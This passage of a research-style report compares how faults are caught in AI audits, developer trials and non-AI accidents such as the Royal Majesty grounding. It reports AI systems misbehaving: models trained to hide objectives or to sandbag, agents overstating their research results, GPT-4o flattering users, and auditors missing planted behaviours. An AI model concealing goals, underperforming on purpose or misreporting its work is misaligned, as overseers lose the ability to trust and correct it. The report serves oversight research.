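AI judges gained less consistently. Given no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent with debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though this could have been chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve results. A company that replaced its human judges with cheaper models could not assume that debate would help the models in the same way.

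The benefit also depends on what people already believe. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims. Debate led to more accurate judgements than a single adviser did. It improved accuracy by 15.2 per cent among people with mainstream views and by less among sceptics, who presumably had more errors to correct.

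The benefit of assistance can disappear when it is compared with asking a good model directly. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies that compared more structured kinds of assistance with consulting a highly accurate AI. Neither found an overall advantage for the structured assistance, although the second used more committed participants and let them search the internet freely. The full title describes confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe, as a challenge for this kind of oversight.

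Debate seems to work mainly by giving the judge information, which helps reconcile these findings. In their review of earlier experiments, Carro and colleagues report that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. When the debaters had no such advantage, AI judges that read debates did not consistently beat those that answered directly. Another study found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate will therefore help less when neither debater has much information to add.

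### Whether developers know how much AI helps them

Judges in these experiments checked one answer at a time. People who use AI in their work also have to judge whether it is helping overall, and they can get this wrong even in a field they know well.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 16 experienced programmers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The programmers had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI for each one. Most used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

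Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would reduce the time their tasks took by 24 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted reductions of 39 and 38 per cent respectively. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards the developers estimated that it had cut the time by 20 per cent. At those rates, a task that would take an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, while the developers believed it had taken 48.

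With so few developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 per cent. Even the lower end is a slowdown, whereas the developers believed they had saved 20 per cent of their time. Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible explanations, including flaws in the experiment, and found evidence that five contributed. Several were specific to the setting of large, mature projects with strict standards, so the result does not apply to programming in general.

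The developers themselves reported how long they spent on each task, so they had the relevant data, but they could not easily have learned from it whether AI slowed them down. Each person did about 15 tasks and never did the same task both with and without AI. If the times varied around the two-hour average with a standard deviation of one hour, the difference between the averages of eight tasks with AI and eight without would have a standard error of 30 minutes, while the effect itself was only about 23 minutes. This explains why individual developers did not detect a slowdown, but not why they were confident of a speed-up.

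In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and that the new recruits took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

METR regards these estimates as unreliable and thinks the real gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they would not want to do without it. One finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people from taking part. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task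 had taken.

The trial therefore lost the comparisons that would have been most informative. A person who always uses a tool has no results without it to compare against. As the tool becomes more useful, people are less willing to work without it, so its effect becomes harder to measure.

In early 2026 METR also asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times (METR, 2026). METR thinks that people use AI to do extra tasks that are quick with AI but less important, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a researcher's data. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied, so the respondents may not be typical.

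The survey's answers are hard to check. Seven respondents said in at least two ways that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could examine public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave lower estimates than any other group, possibly because they knew about the first trial. They may have been better calibrated or have overcorrected.

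### When AI agents report on their own research

An operator who delegates a whole project often sees little except the system's own report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI agents can discover new machine-learning techniques on their own. The agents had to invent a technique for training language models that was as good as one human researchers had recently published, which the agents had never seen. In the published technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

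GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Both agents' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already had information about the human technique.

Epoch AI could tell how far short the agents fell because it had a human result for comparison. A company that asks an agent for a new technique has no such benchmark. It can rerun the agent's experiments to check whether a claimed gain is real, but it won't know how much better someone else might have done. The test covered only one technique and a few models, which is too little to estimate how often agents exaggerate.

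*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports on two case studies from July 2026 in which agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions. The researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. The paper also points out that most tests of AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify. Good scores on those tests are least informative about projects where an operator would have to rely on the agent's own account.

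### Blind audits

In the experiments described so far, the people checking an AI's work knew what it was supposed to do. In a blind audit, researchers put a fault or hidden aim into a model, and other people try to find it without knowing what it is.

For an audit described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward and trained it not to reveal this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective. This shows that an audit can succeed, but the experiment tested only one hidden objective, and three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent.

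In another 2025 exercise, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, some models were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. Auditors with only black-box access, who could see just the models' inputs and outputs, could not identify which ones.

Audits by people are slow to organise, and auditors who have learned the answer cannot try again. Trenton Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. The agents investigated the model that Marks and colleagues built. Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to many models to compare auditing tools.

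### Detection rates in AuditBench

AuditBench contains 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic.

Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to train each behaviour into models. Some models learned it from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. Further training, either milder or stronger, then made every model less likely to admit the behaviour when asked. These combinations give four models for each of the 14 behaviours.

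The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, wrote up to a fixed amount of text, and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another AI judged any guess correct. Each set of tools had 16 runs on every model, or 896 in all.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. Sheshadri and colleagues then added one tool at a time.

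| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text outside the chat format, with a helper AI supplying prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper AI | 53.2% |
| Choosing the opening words of the model's reply, with a helper AI | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without a helper AI | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reading summaries of earlier automated conversations | 30.9% |
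| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the model's internal workings. The five tools with that access raised the success rate from 40.2 to an average of 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the milder further training, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training. These results show that this agent made poor use of internal access. Such access could still be useful elsewhere, since the sandbagging exercise had shown that questioning a model may not be enough.

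The agent's success depended as much on how the model had acquired its behaviour as on the tool. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the milder further training. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool's 58 per cent success rate therefore averages high rates on some models and low rates on others.

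Repeating an audit also has limited value for an operator, because ordinary chat found some behaviours in nearly every run and others hardly ever. In one group of models, it found a bias against regulation of AI in only 1 run out of 16. At that rate, three runs would find the bias about 18 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent if every run had an independent 35.5 per cent chance of success. Changing the tool helped far more, since two of the tools with a helper AI found the same bias in 15 runs out of 16.

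All these figures measure how often the agent found a planted behaviour. Every model in AuditBench had one, and the agent knew that it was looking for one. The benchmark does not measure how often an auditor would correctly clear a model with nothing to find, and an agent that always makes ten guesses would list ten suspicions about that model too. Even in a successful run, most of the guesses may be wrong, so a developer auditing a real model would need another way to decide which to take seriously.

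### Evidence that auditors did not use

Auditing agents sometimes had the evidence but did not recognise it. One model's hidden behaviour was writing programs that give the expected answers to particular tests without solving the problem. A tool that labels parts of a model's internal activity returned labels for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a direct clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but agents mistook it for excessive agreement with the user.

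Pilots made a similar mistake when they looked at a display showing that the autopilot was in the wrong mode and did nothing. In both cases the instrument worked, but whoever read it did not connect the reading with the fault.

Other agents often did not use their tools. In two-thirds of the runs where Sheshadri and colleagues gave agents the tool for continuing raw text but no helper AI, the agents never used it. Adding the helper addressed this because it automatically tried many varied prompts and gave the agent all the results.

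A tool could also distract agents from better leads. Agents that read summaries of earlier conversations asked the model about a third as many questions as agents without them. They were better at finding that a model deferred to users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, against 17) but worse at finding that a model withheld information out of concern for animals (37 of 64, against 60). The attempt to make models more honest often led them to admit faults they did not have, and the agents wasted time following these up.

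Sheshadri and colleagues expect some of these problems to shrink as agents improve. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even at its release, so stronger agents may already do better with the same tools. The results are better evidence of the obstacles auditors face than of the best success rate possible today.

### Planted faults and natural ones

A check that catches planted faults may not catch natural ones, and the clearest evidence comes from Wen and colleagues. Earlier researchers had trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise flawed code from a model deliberately trained to produce it. Given one flawed program and one sound one, the probe ranked them correctly 99.3 per cent of the time. Wen and colleagues built a similar probe and tried to improve it, but it did little better than chance on their own model, whose misleading errors had arisen from ordinary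 training that rewarded approval.

The faults trained into AuditBench's models may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and others showing that narrow training of this kind changes a small part of a model's internal representations in ways that people can interpret. A behaviour that emerged gradually from a model's whole training might leave less obvious traces.

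Planted faults can also be harder for people to catch than natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found this with bugs their contractors inserted, which were also more severe on average than the natural bugs in their data. But a reviewer had already caught the natural bugs, so the comparison leaves out any that were too subtle for that reviewer.

Software engineers sometimes plant bugs in a program to estimate how many natural ones remain after review. The estimate depends on how easy natural bugs are to find compared with planted ones, which this method does not measure. Suppose reviewers find 8 of 10 planted bugs and 16 natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the reviewers have found 80 per cent of the natural bugs, so there were 20 and 4 remain. If natural bugs are only half as likely to be found, the reviewers have found 40 per cent of them, so there were 40 and 24 remain.

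An operator can get some evidence by checking a sample of natural outputs much more thoroughly than usual. Wen and colleagues could measure their judges' errors because they had an average of 34 tests for each programming problem, and because several people working without time limits had agreed on the answers to the questions about the passages. No comparable standard exists for audits of whole models. Nobody knows which way of planting a behaviour best resembles what might go wrong in a future model, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on models trained in many different ways. A tool that works on only one kind of model could give developers false confidence.

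## Accident investigations, field records and surveys outside AI

Accident reports and field records describe faults that nobody planted, whereas in a blind audit someone always knows what there is to find. The operators involved had years of experience and a great deal to lose. But the reports and records include only the cases that were discovered, and the people who wrote them already knew the outcomes.

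### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston just after noon on 9 June 1995. The navigator set the autopilot to follow a programmed route and correct for wind and current. The next night the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles west of that route, with 1,509 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

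About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its heading, speed and last known position. The autopilot treated these estimates as satellite positions, so it stopped correcting for wind and current. An east-northeasterly wind and sea pushed the ship off its route by an average of about half a mile an hour, while the map on the bridge showed it on course.

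The receiver signalled the change by chirping for one second, then displaying the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The officers testified that they knew what the letters meant but had not seen them, although they read their hourly positions from the same receiver. The receiver also marked its data as invalid. The autopilot did not check for that mark, because its designers expected a receiver without a satellite signal to send blanks or an unchanging position. The receiver could also have set off a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

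Signs also appeared outside the ship on the last evening. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably another buoy, some 15 miles from the expected one, but glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it. The second officer, who relieved him, never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. When lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water ahead, the second officer acknowledged each report but did nothing.

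Fishermen were the first to notice, when they saw a cruise ship where large ships seldom went. They radioed at about 20:42, but the call did not sound urgent and nobody on the ship acted on it. At about 22:20 the ship suddenly veered and heeled. The master ran to the bridge, switched on a second radar and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away. The ship grounded at 22:25, about 33.5 hours after the antenna failed. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

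### Why the position checks were not independent

The master required the officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, and he compared the chart with the electronic map when he visited the bridge. Both used positions from the same GPS receiver, so they would have agreed wherever the ship was, although the officers had reason to think they were checking its position.

The autopilot did its own dead reckoning and sounded an alarm if the result differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. This check was useful while the receiver had satellite signals. Once the receiver also used dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same compass and speed readings. If the wind pushed the ship half a mile west, neither calculation included the drift, so the difference between them stayed close to zero.

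The alarm had usually sounded for an earlier kind of fault, in which poor satellite reception made the GPS position jump about and the map move erratically. The officers called this "chopping", and from it they came to expect that a GPS fault would be easy to notice. In February 1995 the company moved the antenna to reduce chopping, and the crew complained much less afterwards. But at the time of the accident, the antenna cable lay unprotected on a roof where employees sometimes walked. The NTSB could not determine whether someone had tripped over it.

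Two other instruments on board could have revealed the error. One was Loran-C, a navigation system that uses radio stations on land. It gave the correct position when the master had it checked after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the Loran-C and GPS positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found a difference of about a mile. If the ship drifted at a steady rate, however, it was already about 14 miles off course at 17:00. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

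The other was the depth sounder. Its alarm should have been set to go off when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but it was still at the harbour setting of 0 metres. At the normal setting, it might have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

### A function missing from the pilots' model

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. All 189 people on board died, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's notice *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. The pilots held the nose up to climb, but an automatic function called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

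MCAS was supposed to lower the nose when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. It relied on one sensor, which was faulty and made the angle seem too steep. MCAS therefore lowered the nose, as its designers had specified for such a reading, when the pilots wanted it up. The Indonesian investigators' report, KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), calls the function "undisclosed". The Independent quotes their finding that the absence of MCAS from manuals and training made it difficult for the crew to diagnose the problem.

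Under Degani and Heymann's test, this was a blocking state, because the aircraft did something that the pilots' model did not include. The crew could tell that something was wrong, but they never identified the cause. Warnings sounded almost from take-off, the trim wheel beside them turned without a command, and the captain countered the nose-down movements more than 20 times.

Another crew had the same trouble in the same aircraft the day before. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped them, and they switched off the electric trim and completed the flight. But KNKT found that their entry in the defect log was incomplete, and nobody fixed the underlying fault.

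In its safety assessment, Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an unintended MCAS activation, but the NTSB found that the accident crews did not respond as assumed. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said in a statement reported by the Flight Safety Foundation that these pilots had faced several alarms at once. The single bad sensor had also triggered warnings about stalling and unreliable airspeed, which drew attention away from the trim.

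A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, about six minutes after take-off, bringing the number of deaths in the two crashes to 346. By then Boeing had told airlines about MCAS. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim, but at high speed they could not move the trim by hand. They apparently switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Telling pilots about MCAS was therefore not enough to make the aircraft safe.

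Boeing later changed MCAS so that it turns on only if two sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes the nose down harder than the pilots can counteract by pulling back. The NTSB had recommended a similar comparison of independent position receivers after the Royal Majesty accident. If two sensors disagree, the computer should not rely on either without further evidence, because the disagreement does not show which one is wrong.

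### Gray failure in cloud computing

Accidents like these are rare, but operators of computer networks see many faults because the networks have so many components. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) examines incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. In a gray failure, at least one person or program using the system finds that it is not working properly, while the part of the system that should detect failures finds no problem.

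In one type of incident on Azure, a software bug cut the network connection of a customer's virtual machine, a simulated computer that Azure was supposed to keep running and connected. The failure detector relied on a "heartbeat", a regular message indicating that the machine was running, which travelled by a different route and kept arriving. Counters inside the virtual machine showed network traffic dropping soon after the fault began, but the detector did not read them, so Azure did not respond until the customer complained. Huang and colleagues call the delay long but give no average.

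Another incident began with a storage server that was running out of capacity. The program that distributed data among the servers was supposed to send it only to those that could handle it, but a bug kept it from detecting this server's shortage. It kept sending data until the server crashed, and sent more after each restart. Customers' virtual machines were already getting errors before a failure detector eventually registered the repeated restarts and took the server out of service. Removing it put more load on the other servers, which began to fail in the same way, and the failures had become a cascade by the time the system detected the wider problem.

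Backup components can make gray failures worse. Suppose a request needs answers from 200 servers and each message passes through one of *n* switches, chosen at random. The chance that the request uses a particular switch at least once is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)²⁰⁰, which is over 99 per cent even with 40 switches. The network routes messages around a switch that stops completely, but it keeps using one that silently loses some messages, so nearly every request is at risk of delay. If each switch has a 1 per cent chance of silently losing messages, the chance that at least one does so rises from about 4 per cent with 4 switches to 33 per cent with 40.

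Huang and colleagues say that, in their experience, gray failure is behind most cloud incidents, but they give no count. They recommend monitoring several signs of health and sending test messages that imitate what users do. Operators can also combine reports from many machines. The Azure team mapped virtual disk failures across the network and traced many of them to overloaded storage or to switches that had restarted. Without such evidence, the teams responsible for different parts of the system sometimes blamed one another. In *Gray Failure*, an industry conference talk, Li and Huang (2024) still attributed major cloud breakdowns to such failures.

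### Processors that silently give wrong answers

Some processors carry out a calculation incorrectly without reporting an error. In 2021, Harish Dixit and colleagues at Facebook described a program that lost some of the files it was supposed to decompress. The program calculated each file's size before decompressing it. One part of one processor calculated 1.1⁵³ as 0, when the answer, ignoring decimals, is 156, so the program treated the file as empty and skipped it. The same part calculated 1.1⁵² correctly. The processor gave no warning, but the program's users noticed that files were missing. Dixit and colleagues warned that tracing such errors can take engineers months.

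Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported in 2021 that a few processor cores per several thousand machines were faulty. Facebook's tests found hundreds of faulty processors in hundreds of thousands of machines. In 2023, a study of more than a million processors at Alibaba found that 3.61 in every 10,000 gave silent errors. Nearly a tenth of these faulty processors had passed every test before entering service, and only later routine tests caught them.

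These rates are more informative than most field evidence because the operators tested large numbers of processors instead of waiting for complaints. They could do so because they knew the right answers to the test calculations. The rates are still minimums, since a test can only find errors in the calculations it includes.

In one of Google's examples, a check run on the faulty core would have had the same flaw as the checks on the Royal Majesty. The core encrypted data incorrectly but made a matching error when decrypting them, so the original data came back intact and the check would have found nothing wrong. Decrypting the data on any other core produced gibberish.

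### The algorithm that predicted cost

In all these cases, someone could have compared what the system did with what it was supposed to do. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examines a system that did what its developers had asked. American hospitals and insurers used it to choose patients for extra care. They wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

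The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But at the same level of illness, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less on average, partly because they had less access to care. They therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. Among patients with scores just high enough for automatic enrolment in the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

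Obermeyer and colleagues had access to both the algorithm's scores and the patients' medical records, so they could compare the scores with a measure of health that the algorithm had not been trained to predict. An operator who checked only predicted costs against actual costs would have concluded that the algorithm was working. The records covered 2013 to 2015 and the study appeared in October 2019, so the gap had existed for at least four years before anyone published it.

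If the scores had reflected illness equally for both groups, Black patients would have made up 46.5 per cent of those automatically enrolled instead of 17.7 per cent. The developer confirmed the bias in its own national data. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent. Recorded illness is also a proxy, since doctors cannot record a condition they have not diagnosed, but it was still a useful check because its errors differed from the cost data's.

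### How often pilots are surprised

Surveys can cover departures from intended behaviour that are too minor for an accident report. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, asked 200 Dutch airline pilots about times when the automation did something they had not expected. They reported an average of about three a year. The median pilot made 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise in every 110 flights. Pilots with less flying experience had more surprises, as did those on duty for more than eight hours.

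Few of these events were serious. *Models of Automation Surprise* (de Boer and Dekker, 2017), which used the same survey, reported that 90 per cent of them did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong altitude, and that only one damaged the aircraft. De Boer and Hurts estimated that, once every one to three years, each pilot has an event serious enough to report.

*Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*, a survey of 145 pilots in June 2021, gave similar results. The pilots reported an average of two cases of mode confusion a year, though a third had had none in the past year. The most common consequence was having to correct the aircraft's vertical path, and 12 pilots mentioned an unstable approach and a second attempt at landing. One cited an accident but gave no details. The pilots most often named the vertical navigation modes as confusing,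 and these had also caused trouble in the simulator study that tracked pilots' eyes.

| How the pilot found out | Dutch pilots | Brazilian pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed it personally | 89% | 81% |
| Another crew member | 5% | 17% |
| An alert | 7% | 1% |

Pilots can report only the surprises that someone noticed, so these figures do not necessarily contradict the simulator study, in which most pilots did not correct a wrong mode before the descent. If the autopilot enters an unintended mode 20 times in a year and the pilot notices 3 of them, the survey will record 3 surprises, all discovered by the pilot, just as it would if there had been only 3. The surveys therefore show that when pilots discover a surprise, they usually do so without an alarm, but not how often they fail to discover one.

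Newer surveys provide less information about frequency. Ko, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2025) recruited 92 pilots through LinkedIn for *Evaluation of Fixed-Wing Pilot Strategies in Startle and Surprise Events* and asked about events that had startled or surprised them. Automation surprises were the most common, ahead of engine failures and lightning strikes, and were among the events that caused the highest workload. In *Recovery from startle and surprise* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2025), 91 per cent of 239 pilots at one European airline said they had been startled or surprised in flight. The airline had about 3,500 pilots, so most did not answer, and those who had been startled or surprised may have been more likely to do so.

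### Hindsight and missing cases

People who know that an accident happened judge the decisions before it more harshly. In 1991, Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. Reviewers read the same case details, except that some were told the harm was temporary and others that it was permanent. Describing a temporary injury as permanent reduced the share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate by 31 percentage points.

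Hindsight can also change what people think the rules were. Husemann, Ladkin and colleagues wrote in *A WBA of the Royal Majesty Accident* (2003) that hourly comparison of GPS and Loran-C was standard procedure on the ship. According to the NTSB, the company's instructions required officers to check the position at least every 30 minutes but did not specify a method or require them to compare the two systems.

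The second officer's inaction still looks poor after allowing for hindsight. Suppose a ship is badly off course on 1 night in 10,000, and an officer on a correct course fails to see an expected buoy on 1 night in 20. When a buoy is missing, the ship is off course only about once in 500 times, so ignoring that sign alone may seem reasonable. But suppose unfamiliar lights and discoloured water are each as common as a missing buoy on a correct course, and the three signs occur independently. When all three occur on the same night, the chance that the ship is off course rises to about 44 per cent. Each sign was easy to explain away on its own, but he could have checked them all by looking at the Loran-C.

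Husemann and colleagues looked for causes by asking whether each event would have happened without an earlier one. This method can show that a connected alarm or a working depth alarm would probably have prevented the grounding, but not how many other ships sailed safely with the same weaknesses. An operator would need that number to estimate the risk.

Field records also leave out faults that people caught and dealt with. The incomplete defect entry on the flight before Lion Air 610 would have attracted little interest if the next flight had landed safely. *Fail-slow at Scale* (2018) collected 101 reports of computer hardware that still ran, but much more slowly than it should, such as processors at half speed for lack of power. Engineers wrote these reports about incidents they still remembered. The incidents went back to 2000, but most were from after 2010. Engineers may have forgotten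 older incidents, which could explain at least some of the apparent increase.

Faults that nobody noticed are missing from the records, which makes detection look better and faster than it is. If an operator discovers half of all faults within a day and never discovers the rest, every recorded fault will have been found within a day. Investigations are therefore useful for learning how a gap can stay hidden, but they are poor evidence of how often that happens. Estimating the frequency requires examining cases that gave no cause for concern, as Alibaba did with its processors and Obermeyer and colleagues did with patients' records.

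### Whether such accidents are unavoidable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by Three Mile Island, that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw and operators cannot quickly understand, and tight coupling leaves little time or slack to recover between one step and the next. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are very rare.

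He thought better management could not solve the problem because complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of organisation. People on the spot in a complex system need the freedom to investigate and improvise, but everyone in a tightly coupled system has to follow a central plan immediately. Adding safety devices may not help either, since they make the system more complex and can fail in unexpected ways.

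In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began studying organisations that ran hazardous systems with few serious accidents, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. They found that these organisations could switch between central control and decisions by people on the spot. On a carrier, officers normally gave orders through a strict hierarchy, but even a junior sailor could stop a landing that looked dangerous. In an often-repeated example, a sailor on the Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Aircraft were sent to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool, and the next day the sailor received a formal commendation.

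Rewarding such reports makes people more willing to describe a fault they caused or caught, which addresses one of the weaknesses in field records. It would also have helped on the Royal Majesty, where the second officer concealed the missing buoy from the master. But the researchers chose these organisations for their good records and did not compare them with similar organisations that had accidents. Those organisations may have had many of the same practices.

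A good record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. If a plant has run for 20 years without a serious accident, and the risk is the same each year, the 95 per cent upper bound on that risk is still about 14 per cent a year. Scott Sagan examined one such record in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators mistakenly reported a missile heading for Florida because someone was running a test tape of an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon. Sagan concluded that the history fitted Perrow's theory better than the more optimistic one.

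Critics also object that complexity and coupling are hard to measure, so analysts can apply the labels after an accident. Nancy Leveson and colleagues argued in 2009 that both sides of the debate had treated these properties too much as fixed. Air traffic controllers, for instance, keep aircraft far enough apart that a problem with one need not immediately affect another. This makes the system less tightly coupled and gives controllers time to notice and correct mistakes.

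The Royal Majesty accident fits only half of Perrow's description. The receiver's backup mode disabled the autopilot's alarm, which is the kind of interaction he described, and neither manufacturer had foreseen it. But the system was not tightly coupled. The crew had more than a day to compare two instruments already on board, and they could have seen that the positions disagreed without understanding the fault.

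## What has been found in AI systems in use

Most of the detailed accounts of failures in AI systems in use come from the companies that run them. These companies have logs that outsiders rarely see, but they choose which failures to write about. Their accounts are most credible when a company admits that its own checks passed a faulty system, since it has little reason to invent that.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

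On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, none of which the company had intended.

OpenAI had believed the update was an improvement. Its automated tests mostly gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the model in a trial seemed to like it. But none of OpenAI's tests before release was designed to measure flattery. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, although they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results than to these impressions, and released the update.

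The trial was a poor check because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on the same kind of ratings. These ratings can favour agreeable answers, so a model that had learned to flatter would tend to do well in the trial. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

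Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's written specification for its models has a section against sycophancy. OpenAI had not turned that section into a test. The flattery was an execution gap if judged by the written specification, but a specification gap if judged by the rewards that shaped the model.

By Sunday 27 April, three days after the release began, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

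OpenAI concluded that it should have listened to the testers, and said that it would let such impressions block a release in future. That may be right, but OpenAI judged this with hindsight. By then it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and it did not report in its account how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. If that happened often, their doubts about this one were weak evidence. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy, which should catch that fault if it recurs, but not faults that nobody has thought to measure.

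### Three bugs in Claude's servers

The change in OpenAI's model affected everyone who used it. Faults that affect only some requests can take much longer to find. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three overlapping bugs made the company's model, Claude, give worse answers to some users in August and September 2025. Anthropic believed that Claude was giving answers of the same quality on every type of server.

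| Fault | What users could see | Began | Fix or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Worse answers | 5 August | From 4 September |
| Wrong settings on some servers | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | 25 August | 2 September |
| A bug in the software that prepares programs for Google's chips | Sometimes the wrong choice of next word | 25–26 August | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

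Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic found it hard to distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. By then, the routing fault had been running for about three weeks.

That fault initially affected 0.8 per cent of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, a share so small that a benchmark would miss it. Suppose Claude normally answers 80 per cent of benchmark questions correctly, and that every misrouted question gets a wrong answer. The score would fall by 0.64 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 fresh questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. The test would need roughly 16,000 questions for the drop to be twice the normal variation. Many misrouted requests presumably still got a correct answer, so the real drop would have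 been smaller.

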